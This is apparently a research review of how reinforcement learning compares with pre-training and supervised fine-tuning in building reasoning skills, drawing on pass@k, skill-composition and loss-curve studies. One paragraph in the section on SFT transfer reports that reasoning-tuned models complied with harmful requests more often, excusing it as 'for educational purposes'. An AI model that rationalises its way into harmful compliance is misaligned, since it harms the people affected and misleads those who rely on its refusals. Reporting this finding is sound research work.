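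Tests limit how many tokens a model may write, so a model can score better after RL just because it finishes in time. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counted a gain as new knowledge only if the base model had finished eight attempts and got every one wrong. This can still overcount new knowledge, because a model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails eight attempts in a row 43% of the time. Even so, the paper found that RL mostly helped models finish and answer more reliably, and rarely let them solve something new.

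Small changes can produce much of that improvement. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that making a model begin its answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for Alibaba's Qwen3, recovers much of the gain from RL. Its subtitle describes RL's contribution as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". The importance of a few decisions also weakens one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They found that the RL model's solutions to two AIME problems had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that it gave their tokens a fairly high average probability, and inferred that the base model could have written them. But that average can hide a rare decision, because one decisive token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by less than 1%.

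### Why RL needs some success to start with

Patel's comparison of how much a model can learn from one example helps explain these results. The table shows this comparison for a range of values of p, the model's chance of being right.

| Chance of a right answer (p) | Bits from seeing the answer | Most bits from a pass-or-fail verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
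| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Once a model is right more than half the time, a verdict of right or wrong supplies more information than seeing the correct answer does. Patel argues that the two methods still aren't evenly matched, because scaling laws imply that each tenfold improvement in the model's chance of being right takes about the same amount of computation. To get from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2, a model has to make four tenfold improvements before it reaches 1 in 10, and until then each verdict supplies less than half a bit. Learning is also erratic at this stage, because most batches contain no success and teach almost nothing, and then one lucky success pushes the weights sharply in one direction.

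This creates a selection effect in studies like Yue and colleagues'. RL has nothing to reinforce if the base model almost never solves a kind of problem, so the RL models worth testing are those whose base models already had some success. Patel's counterexample is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which in 2016 played a famous move that human experts had not expected. AlphaGo practised against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was, and each result supplied close to one bit of information. It also used a great deal of computation for its time.

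RL's disadvantage in information per token grows as tasks get longer. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that each token late in pre-training supplies about 3 bits. As a check, he divides his estimate of the capacity of GPT-4's weights, roughly 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens, which also gives 3. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens on a contest problem before it learns whether its answer is correct, so it receives less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that would take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses that the model writes a million tokens, so it receives less than one bit per million.

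Ord presents these figures as upper limits and gives reasons for caution. Partial credit can supply more than one bit per attempt. A model may not absorb all the information in a token, and much of what it learns from web text is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a forum comment. Patel goes further and argues that RL's few bits are worth more. Pre-training teaches a model what internet text looks like, which is only partly related to doing useful work. Even text that explains how to do a task doesn't show a model how to correct its own mistakes or use its own odd mixture of strengths. But Patel adds that a model can only gain these bits from RL once it succeeds reasonably often.

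Bits per token are therefore a poor guide to how much RL improves a model on the task it practises, where the gains are large. Ord thinks they matter for how broadly RL improves a model. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single Atari games, but learning one game usually interfered with learning another. Ord expected that, as developers shifted from pre-training to RL, high scores on targeted tests would become less predictive of untested skills. The experiments that varied the number of RL environments suggest that how well those scores predict untested skills also depends on how varied the RL is.

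### Echoes of pre-training

RL partly strengthens a style of answering. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text mixed with up to three collections of worked problems. Two collections gave solutions as code, in different styles, and the third used ordinary language, so the researchers could tell which collection an answer resembled.

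RL training on school mathematics problems rewarded only correct answers. Within one epoch, a small model that had learned all three formats was writing almost entirely in one, a simple code format. Most of its gain in pass@1 came during this switch, and its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the base model kept pass@64 steady and gave about the same pass@1, which is more evidence that RL need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

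RL usually picked the format in which the model was most accurate, even when another was more common. Before RL, one small model gave 28% of its answers in the simple code format and 62% in the other code format, but after RL it used the simple one. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the other code format in pre-training, RL settled on that format although the model was less accurate in it, and the final score was lower. The larger models mostly chose ordinary language.

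Amplification doesn't explain all of the gains, because RL also improved a small model that was pre-trained on a single format and so had no other format to switch to. Part of that improvement came from a more consistent style. RL on easy problems also improved results on harder tests that the models had not practised. Some of the pre-training collections included problems derived from the training questions of one of those tests, so these gains may again come from better use of what the models had read.

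### Learning to combine skills

A model can know every step of a solution and still fail to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine such steps, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 25 simple operations on strings of letters. They gave the operations meaningless names, such as func_16 for the one that removes repeated neighbouring letters. Another operation removes vowels. Applying these two in order turns "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "ths".

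The model first learned each operation separately. The team showed it the definitions, collected its correct answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the definitions removed. From then on it saw only the operations' names. The team split the operations into two sets, ran RL on combinations from one set, and tested the model on combinations from the other, so no tested combination had appeared in RL.

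After RL on single operations, the model scored about 90% on single operations but below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. After RL on pairs, it scored 64% on pairs, about 30% on chains of three and 15% on chains of four. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the same pairs reached only 15% on pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three.

On longer chains, the gap also grew with the number of attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. On chains of five, a model trained by RL on single operations and pairs led the model without RL by 4 points at one attempt and by about 25 at roughly 1,000. On single operations and pairs, which the model without RL could often solve given enough attempts, the gap shrank with more attempts, as usual. Yuan and colleagues therefore argue that tests mixing easy and hard problems can hide new skills.

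RL on string operations also improved a model's performance on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. The model had learned the basics of Countdown but had never been trained on the puzzle by RL. RL on string operations, including pairs of them, raised its score on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, compared with about 20% after RL on single operations alone. A model that had not learned the basics failed completely.

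The string result may not show that RL added a new ability. Before RL, more than half of the model's answers to chains of three operations ignored the nesting. Llama should already have been able to handle nesting, because its pre-training data included plenty of code with nested functions. But the team had just fine-tuned it on about 116,000 examples with exactly one operation each, and perhaps RL partly undid a habit of ignoring nesting that came from this fine-tuning.

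Abdulsalam and colleagues make a related objection, that a model pre-trained on the web may already have learned to combine operations. To avoid this, they pre-trained a small model from scratch on an invented grammar, whose rules replace a letter with a string or a string with a letter. If "ae" shrinks to "c" and "bc" shrinks to "a", the model can turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". The pre-training data contained only single steps like these. RL then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. Step-by-step solutions to harder problems exceeded this limit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a".

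On the two hardest groups, with 16 problems each, the pre-trained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps, and valid shortcuts overtook single steps after about 12,500 rounds of training. By the end, most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had found earlier, so it was accumulating them.

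Pre-training still mattered, since RL found few shortcuts when the pre-training text had rarely shown several shrinking steps in a row. Adding shrinking steps that weren't in a row didn't help.

Something similar happened when Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logical circuits. After fine-tuning on single steps, it solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the token limit but hardly any of the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, in four groups of increasing difficulty. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a simplification that neither fine-tuning nor RL had required.

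These are the clearest cases of RL producing solutions that the earlier model could not produce in practice. However, the hard problems were hard mainly because step-by-step solutions exceeded the token limit, so RL taught the models a shorter way to do something they could already do in pieces.

### When RL fails to combine skills

In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after RL on both, but almost always failed problems that required combining them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that never rewarded combining skills, and their own model failed in the same way after RL on single operations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that RL on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills helps less with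 combined tasks.

In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL rewarded models for combining calculations in chains of three to five. This worked well if the model had first seen worked examples of chains of two, but not at all if it had learned only the separate calculations. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* reports that in Qwen3 and Llama models, the ability to combine skills came from carefully chosen fine-tuning examples, and that RL maintained this ability but did not extend it.

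*Primitives and Paths*, by Anqi Qu, proposes a way to reconcile these results. Before RL, developers would measure how often the base model produces a complete solution and how reliably it carries out each step when told which step to do. A model that does well on both measures will mostly become more reliable, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. A model that can do the steps but rarely completes a solution may learn to combine them if some of its attempts succeed. A model that can't do one of the steps probably needs more supervised training first.

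Qu tested this on strings of five digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Qu fine-tuned three small models differently and then gave them identical RL. The table shows the share of new combinations of operations that each model solved within 64 attempts, before and after RL.

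| Fine-tuning before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, then 300 combinations | 3% → 38% | 9% → 55% | 2% → 24% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% |
| Both, then 100 combinations | 18% → 48% | 7% → 32% | 63% → 99% |
| Both, then 300 combinations | 89% → 100% | 53% → 97% | 99% → 100% |

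In the third row, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly in isolation, but only Gemma learned anything from RL. Although Gemma scored zero on the test before RL, the training records show that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. That small chance of success was apparently enough for it to learn.

The models in the second row don't fit the theory well. They had never practised the second operation by itself and almost always failed when asked to do it alone, yet RL improved them. Qu concedes that the experiments don't show that knowing the separate steps predicts anything beyond how often complete solutions occur.

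*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that a model learns a new action once training has included enough groups of attempts in which that action succeeded. Before training, the researchers could calculate how many groups were needed, and this number held across learning rates, versions of GRPO and model sizes. This may explain much of the disagreement over combining skills. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve pairs given enough attempts, so RL had successes to reinforce, whereas a model that never completes a chain provides none.

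### Whether a new combination is a new ability

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by combining existing abilities. They borrow the idea from an established psychological account of how people learn skills. Long multiplication, for instance, combines single-digit multiplication, addition and carrying, but a child who learns it has clearly learned something.

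A useful test of whether RL added an ability is whether the base model could have found the solution in a realistic number of attempts, and whether the skill then extends to cases outside the training. The base model must have given the combined solution some tiny probability, which RL then raised, but a model gives almost any text some tiny probability. If that counted as already having the ability, no training could ever add one. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would hit on a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts.

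The invented grammar and the logical circuits meet that standard. The string operations probably do too, though Llama's earlier fine-tuning leaves some doubt. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition*, also found that models trained by RL on Countdown can solve puzzles with more numbers and with solution structures they had not practised, though they remain weak on some lopsided structures. Most of the gains on mathematics tests in the pass@k studies don't meet the standard.

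With 25 string operations there are 9,765,625 possible chains of five, so a body of text could easily cover every operation but almost none of the chains. A model that learns to combine operations can do better on all the chains it has never seen, which raises g, the accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. In these experiments, the operations came from next-token prediction, and the models in Qu's experiment that had been trained on only one of the two skills stayed at zero. Even after RL, Llama got only about 30% of chains of three right, whereas a model that gets 90% of single operations right would get about 73% if it combined them without error.

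## The same data under different training objectives

Most of the experiments so far varied the training data. Some studies instead keep the starting model and problems fixed and vary the training method, usually comparing RL with SFT. SFT can stand in for pre-training because it uses the same next-token objective, but it lacks pre-training's breadth. A gap between SFT and RL is therefore evidence only about the objective, not about what pre-training gains from the variety of its data.

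Even when SFT and RL train on the same problems, their data differs, because SFT uses answers from another source and RL uses the model's own attempts.

### A card game with changed rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, taught a model two tasks and then changed the rules.

In the first task, a card game, the model has to make 24 from the values of four playing cards, using each once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the researchers stated this in the prompt. Given an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, a model could answer 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24 under the training rule. Under the new rule that expression equals 33, and the model needs an answer such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3. In the second task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It trained with compass commands such as "east",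 but the test required "left" and "right".

Both tasks had a text version and a picture version. Chu and colleagues first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, then trained it further with either RL or more SFT on expert answers, using the same amount of computation for each. In the card game, a checking program flagged wrong answers, and the model had up to five tries.

| Test | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
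|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards in pictures, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new commands | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in pictures, new commands | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards, after training on black ones | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities, after training in New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The card scores are the share of hands solved. The navigation scores with new commands are the share of single steps that were right, and those for other cities are the share of whole routes that were right. The test in other cities had only 18 routes, so its scores correspond to 3, 2 and 14 correct routes.

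Under the changed rules, SFT hurts performance much more than RL improves it. In navigation training, the correct turn was always a compass direction, so the model could score perfectly while ignoring the list of allowed commands, and SFT seems to have taught it to ignore the list. RL also used a single rule, but it only strengthened things the model already did, which probably left more of its earlier behaviour intact.

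The SFT model also trained on more tokens for the same amount of computation, because RL uses much of its computation to generate attempts. For the card game, the researchers estimated that each training token takes 6 operations per parameter under SFT and 18 under RL. The SFT model therefore trained on about three times as many tokens, all from one game with one rule.

RL's gain under the new card values also depended on how many tries the model had per hand. RL added 0.48 points with one try and 5.99 points with ten.

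Chu and colleagues tried SFT on more varied examples, which included mistakes and the checker's responses. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that the cause was SFT itself rather than its data. But those examples came from one card game, so this is weak evidence about SFT on broader data.

### When SFT does transfer

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the weak transfer, then looked for conditions that would remove it. They fine-tuned Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning written by the larger Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the examples, the model was much better at mathematics, barely better at some programming and science questions, and worse at following instructions.

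They then trained for eight passes over the data. Scores outside mathematics tended to fall at first, then recover and end above the base model's. The versions with the weakest scores tended to write the longest answers, which suggests that the model learned to match the length of the examples before it learned to reason well.

The table shows the effect of changing the examples while keeping the schedule the same. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

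| SFT examples | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same, with only the final write-up | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| The same problems, with short solutions by people | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Countdown puzzles with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

The Countdown result is the strongest evidence against the idea that SFT only memorises. The puzzle teaches no science or programming, yet training on it improved the model on all three tests. The short human-written solutions varied in quality, and some skipped steps. Training on them made the model much worse at programming. A researcher who had used only those solutions might have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise.

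The Countdown examples probably taught a habit of trying something, checking it and backing up when it failed. The knowledge needed for contest mathematics must have come from pre-training. Weaker models gained far less. InternLM2.5-20B, a base model from another Chinese laboratory, rose only from 1.7% to 2.3% on the AIME after Countdown training. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every test after training on the mathematics examples. SFT on reasoning seems to draw out ability that the base model already had, as RL often does.

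The habit also transferred to harmful requests. Models trained on long reasoning complied with them more often, after producing justifications such as "for educational purposes". A rule-based check found such justifications in 67.3% of their responses, compared with 31.0% after SFT on the same problems without the reasoning and 6.3% for the base model.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same base model, with the same problems and number of updates. The SFT model did better on all five reasoning tests, while results on other abilities were mixed. They don't claim SFT is better in general, since the two runs used different amounts of computation. The SFT model also learned from solutions by a larger model that already reasoned well, whereas the RL model learned only from its own attempts.

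### Matching the number of attempts

RL with eight attempts per problem trains on eight times as many solutions as SFT with one solution per problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the gap between RL and SFT comes from this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems, then used SFT to train copies of the same base model on solutions to those problems. The solutions came either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the RL-trained model.

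They scored every model on 12 tests outside mathematics, in subjects such as science, planning and common sense.

| Training | Solutions used for SFT | Average on 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 33.8 |
| RL | | 43.8 |
| SFT, one solution per problem | Qwen3-14B's | 34.9 |
| SFT, one solution per problem | RL-trained model's | 38.7 |
| SFT, 138,000 solutions | Qwen3-14B's | 36.7 |
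| SFT, 138,000 solutions | RL-trained model's | 43.7 |
| SFT, 138,000 solutions | 90% RL-trained model's, 10% Qwen3-14B's | 44.4 |

Hou and colleagues' results suggest that SFT matched RL, but the scores are too close to support their conclusion that SFT can generalise even better. The difference between 44.4 and 43.8 is about one and a half times the standard error of each score, and they trained each model only once. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5.

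SFT did about as well as RL when it copied solutions that RL had made possible. With the same number of solutions from Qwen3-14B, it recovered only about 3 of the 10 points that RL gained. Next-token prediction appears to learn from good solutions about as well as RL does once they exist in the model's own style, and RL's contribution was to produce them.

About 98,600 of the 138,000 solutions ended in a wrong answer, and including them still helped. A wrong solution to a long problem can still contain a lot of sound mathematics. When Hou and colleagues had two other models grade the working in a sample of the wrong solutions, one judged the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases and the other in 82%.

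Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more solutions to a wider range of methods. A language model labelled each solution with the techniques it used, such as parity arguments or completing the square. There were 138 techniques in all. With one solution per problem, the RL-trained model's data included 101 of them at least 100 times each, and with eight solutions per problem it included 132 that often. When the researchers trained only on solutions that used the common techniques, the model's correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, used rare techniques 40 times, compared with 108 after training on the full data. This extends the coverage explanation from subjects to ways of solving a problem.

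Repeating a smaller set of solutions until training used as much computation as RL gave worse transfer. Ren and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. With the same number of updates and examples per update, eight passes through 2,500 examples scored 59.9% on GPQA, against 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Their model was larger and their examples contained long reasoning, which may take several passes to learn. Eight passes through all 20,000, with more examples per update, did best. As in the experiments on breadth, variety helps only when there is enough training to learn from it.

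RL may also train on better problems, because GRPO effectively learns only from those that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. According to Hou and colleagues, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage to this filtering. That paper, on models that handle both images and text, proposes filtering SFT data to narrow the gap. Hou and colleagues got a similar benefit when they dropped every problem the model had never solved during RL. Transfer improved even though the SFT data shrank from roughly 15,000 solutions to 10,000.

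They also give a mathematical argument for why SFT depends on coverage. In their simplified model, a question has K correct answers, each linked to a different clue, and the SFT data mostly shows one of them. The test presents a single clue. SFT passes if the matching answer made up at least 1/log K of its examples, and gets at most half right if the share was 1/K or less. For K = 1,000, those shares are about 14% and 0.1%. RL rewards every correct answer equally, so it learns them all and passes either way. But the proof gives RL the exact average reward over all possible answers, so it leaves out RL's main practical difficulty, which is finding correct answers that a real model might never try.

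### How much of the gap is formatting

About four-fifths of RL's 10-point average gain over 12 tests came from three of them, which covered planning, general reasoning and the knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro. On two tests of common sense, the RL-trained model scored about a point lower than the base model.

On MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained model 45.7%, and the model trained by SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1%. The questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score around 10%, and a model that scores 1.1% is almost certainly giving answers that the marking program can't read. The average therefore partly measures whether a model still states its answer in the expected form after training on mathematics, which is useful but quite different from reasoning on unfamiliar tasks.

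### Smaller changes inside the model

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of RL's advantage in the models' internal activity. They trained two Qwen base models on the same mathematics dataset, with SFT and with RL, and tested them on other subjects. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
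|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |
| SciQ (school science) | 86.9% | 79.4% | 90.7% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 33.7% | 31.2% | 36.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 41.9% | 37.0% | 42.5% |

RL did better than SFT on this model mainly because it lowered scores less. Its largest advantage was 46 points on CommonsenseQA, where RL still lowered the score slightly. RL raised the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, from 20.1% to 50.5% on the same test. The starting score was about what guessing among five options would give, so formatting may again explain some of the gain.

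Shi and colleagues compared the models internally by training a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activity of two models with one shared list of features. For each feature, they measured the share of its weight that went into reconstructing the trained model rather than the base model. A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means only the trained model uses it. After SFT, many features had values above 0.8, and some had values near 0, meaning the trained model had stopped using them. After RL, very few features had values near either extreme. SFT's distinctive features appeared early in training and stayed, while RL's kept changing until near the end.

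They then picked the features that were more active in the RL-trained model on questions it got right and the base model got wrong. They kept those that stood out in all five non-mathematical tests, which left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Switching these features off made the RL-trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions that only they had answered correctly. Setting them to a high value in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the base models' errors.

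This shows that the features affect the answers, but the size of the effect is hard to judge because Shi and colleagues chose questions that the base model had got wrong. On a question with four options, a model that switches at random from its wrong answer to another will be right a third of the time. Many of the reported correction rates are close to that.

The small changes may also come from the training text rather than the objective. A model learning from its own attempts has less to change than one learning to imitate somebody else's style. Hou and colleagues' results fit this, since SFT almost matched RL when its examples came from the RL-trained model. SFT's tendency to damage a finished model is also weak evidence that pre-training generalises badly, because pre-training starts from random weights and has no earlier skills to overwrite.

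### Starting RL before pre-training ends

SFT and RL both normally start from a finished base model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved it at intervals. It then trained each saved version further on mathematics problems, using RL alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL.

After 4 billion tokens, or 8% of pre-training, the model solved about 2% of a school mathematics test on the first attempt, and RL raised this to about 18%. But the 18% comes from the best of four runs, and some of the runs that started this early didn't improve at all. RL worked reliably after about 10 billion tokens of pre-training. From then on, RL alone beat SFT alone on first attempts and matched SFT followed by RL, even though RL alone had no worked solutions to learn from.

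On harder competition problems, RL added 5 to 10 points but never matched SFT, as Patel's comparison of bits would predict for problems that a model almost always fails.

A fifth of the pre-training text was mathematics, so if it was evenly mixed, the model had already trained on about 800 million tokens of mathematics when the earliest RL began, at the 4-billion-token mark. The experiment doesn't show how well early RL would work on a subject that the pre-training text hardly covered.

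RL in this experiment still covered only mathematics, while pre-training covered many subjects. A more even comparison would apply both objectives to the same broad text. Any passage can become an RL task, without anyone building an environment, if the model is rewarded for predicting how the passage continues. *RL Excursions* lists several projects that apply RL to pre-training text, including *Reinforcement Pre-Training* and *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, both from 2025, and notes that they often start from a model that has already had ordinary pre-training. Experiments on such a model can show whether RL learns anything extra from web text, but they can't test the claim of those who want reward-based training from the outset, which is about what RL would learn from that text by itself.

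### One objective for every stage

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, argue that the two objectives are much closer than they look. Let p be a model's chance of solving a problem, which is the total probability, π(y), of all its correct answers y. A form of RL called MaxRL changes the weights in the direction that raises log p fastest. By the chain rule, that direction is:

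∇ log p = Σ (π(y) / p) ∇ log π(y), summed over the correct answers

The fraction π(y)/p is the share of the model's successful attempts that are y. The sum is therefore the average of ∇ log π(y) over those attempts, which is the direction in which next-token prediction would move the weights if the attempts were training text. MaxRL thus amounts to next-token prediction on the model's own successes, which the model generates anew as it improves.

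Song and colleagues weight every token of a correct attempt by one divided by the model's success rate on that problem. If a model solves one problem in four of eight attempts and another in one of eight, each correct attempt gets a weight of 2 on the first problem and 8 on the second. Both problems therefore have the same total influence (4 × 2 = 1 × 8). Under the simplest form of RL, all correct attempts count equally, so the easier problem would have four times the influence of the harder one.

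If pre-training and RL can share an objective, the difference between them is the text, including who wrote it and when the model sees it. This supports Amodei's view that the distinction is a red herring. But the objectives match exactly only for some kinds of RL. GRPO, for example, also makes failed attempts less likely. A shared objective also doesn't show which text teaches skills that carry over to new tasks.

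Because all the data goes through one loss, Song and colleagues could mix kinds of text that developers normally use one after another. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of solved reasoning puzzles, then used RL on puzzles that combined the same steps in new ways. The conventional recipe kept these stages separate. The mixed recipe blended the solved puzzles into the last part of pre-training and, in many runs, included some of them during RL.

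The best mixed runs solved more new puzzles than the best conventional ones, including puzzles larger than any in training. The conventional recipe was more accurate at intermediate amounts of computation. Song and colleagues also tried more versions of the mixed recipe and compared the best run from each recipe, which gives mixing an advantage. Before RL, a conventional model was more accurate than every mixed one on the standard puzzles, so accuracy at that point again predicted the final result poorly.

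They also tried keeping ordinary pre-training text in the mixture during RL. This made the model better at predicting unseen text of the same kind, and slightly better on most general tests. In most comparisons, though, it lowered both accuracy on the reasoning puzzles and the share solved within 16 attempts. In the chess experiments, models with a lower pre-training loss did better after RL, but those models differed in size and amount of pre-training. Here the loss was lower because part of the RL stage was spent on pre-training text, and reasoning was weaker. The model may be too small to do well at both predicting text and reasoning.

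The drawback was smaller in a model with 760 million parameters. Song and colleagues ran RL on mathematics and drew up to 5% of the training tokens from a mixture of web text, mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The model's accuracy on mathematics barely fell, and it became better at predicting such text than it had been before RL, whereas the conventional model became worse. Mixing in more of this text lowered accuracy on programming tests. But when the researchers then ran RL on programming, every model that had trained on the mixture overtook the conventional one in first-attempt accuracy.

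## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Researchers could train the small models in these experiments many times, changing one thing at a time. Nobody outside the leading companies can do that with the largest models. In late 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each published pre-training losses for several years of their own models. Comparing those losses with the finished models' test scores gives a rough idea of how much of the progress since GPT-4 came from better base models and how much from post-training.

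### Reading a loss figure

Log-perplexity is the average penalty per token in a test text. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the text contains the line of code "timeout = 45", and the model gives 50% to "timeout", 90% to the equals sign, 10% to "45" and 80% to the line break. The penalties are 0.69, 0.11, 2.30 and 0.22, and the log-perplexity of the line is their average, 0.83.

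The "45" accounts for about 70% of the total penalty. If the model raised the probability of "45" to 15%, the average penalty would fall to 0.73. But the programmer could just as easily have chosen 30 or 60, so even a perfect model couldn't be sure of the number. The lowest possible loss is therefore above zero, and nobody knows by how much.

Small differences in loss add up over a long text. If a model's loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, it gives the correct next token about 16% more probability on average. Over 100 tokens, that makes the passage about 3 million times as probable.

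### Pachocki's argument

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on held-out code from the company's codebase. The table shows the losses he discussed. The third column converts each loss into an average probability (a geometric mean), assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to this level |
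|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began to solve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| A future model | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki describes pre-training as building a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in fewer bits. He says that compressing a large body of text well produces abilities that nobody designed, which developers then draw out with prompting, fine-tuning and RL. His example is GPT-4, which could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI trained it to do more of this, which led to reasoning models.

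That account fits many of the pass@k results, in which RL mostly made models more reliable at problems they could already solve. But a falling loss doesn't show whether the base model's abilities come from coverage or generalisation, because either would help it predict OpenAI's code. A developer could also lower this loss by adding more code to the pre-training data, without making the model better at anything else.

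Du and colleagues (2024) provide some independent support for Pachocki. They found that models with the same pre-training loss performed alike on a range of tasks, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold. However, the study kept the corpus, tokenizer and model design fixed, whereas OpenAI changed its models and data over the years.

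Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He also lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't reflect advances outside pre-training, such as step-by-step reasoning, which greatly improves a model's results without lowering its loss. Finally, nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach.

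It is hard to say how big an improvement is because the lowest possible loss is unknown. If it is 0.60 on OpenAI's test, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable loss, about twice the share that OpenAI removed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If it is 0.30, the same drop would remove only 15%.

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that developers agree on limits, set partly in terms of loss, and stop at each one until they can monitor their models well enough. These limits would bind both OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither is a neutral judge of loss as a measure.

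### Why loss fell faster in 2026

OpenAI's losses began to fall faster in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This is surprising because each tenfold increase in computation usually reduces loss by less than the one before.

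The first line also averages over a period in which loss fell unevenly. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's. Over the next two years, until o3 in April 2025, loss fell by only about another 0.01, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the figures that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the recent drop as evidence that pre-training can still improve, which is compatible with a long pause before it.

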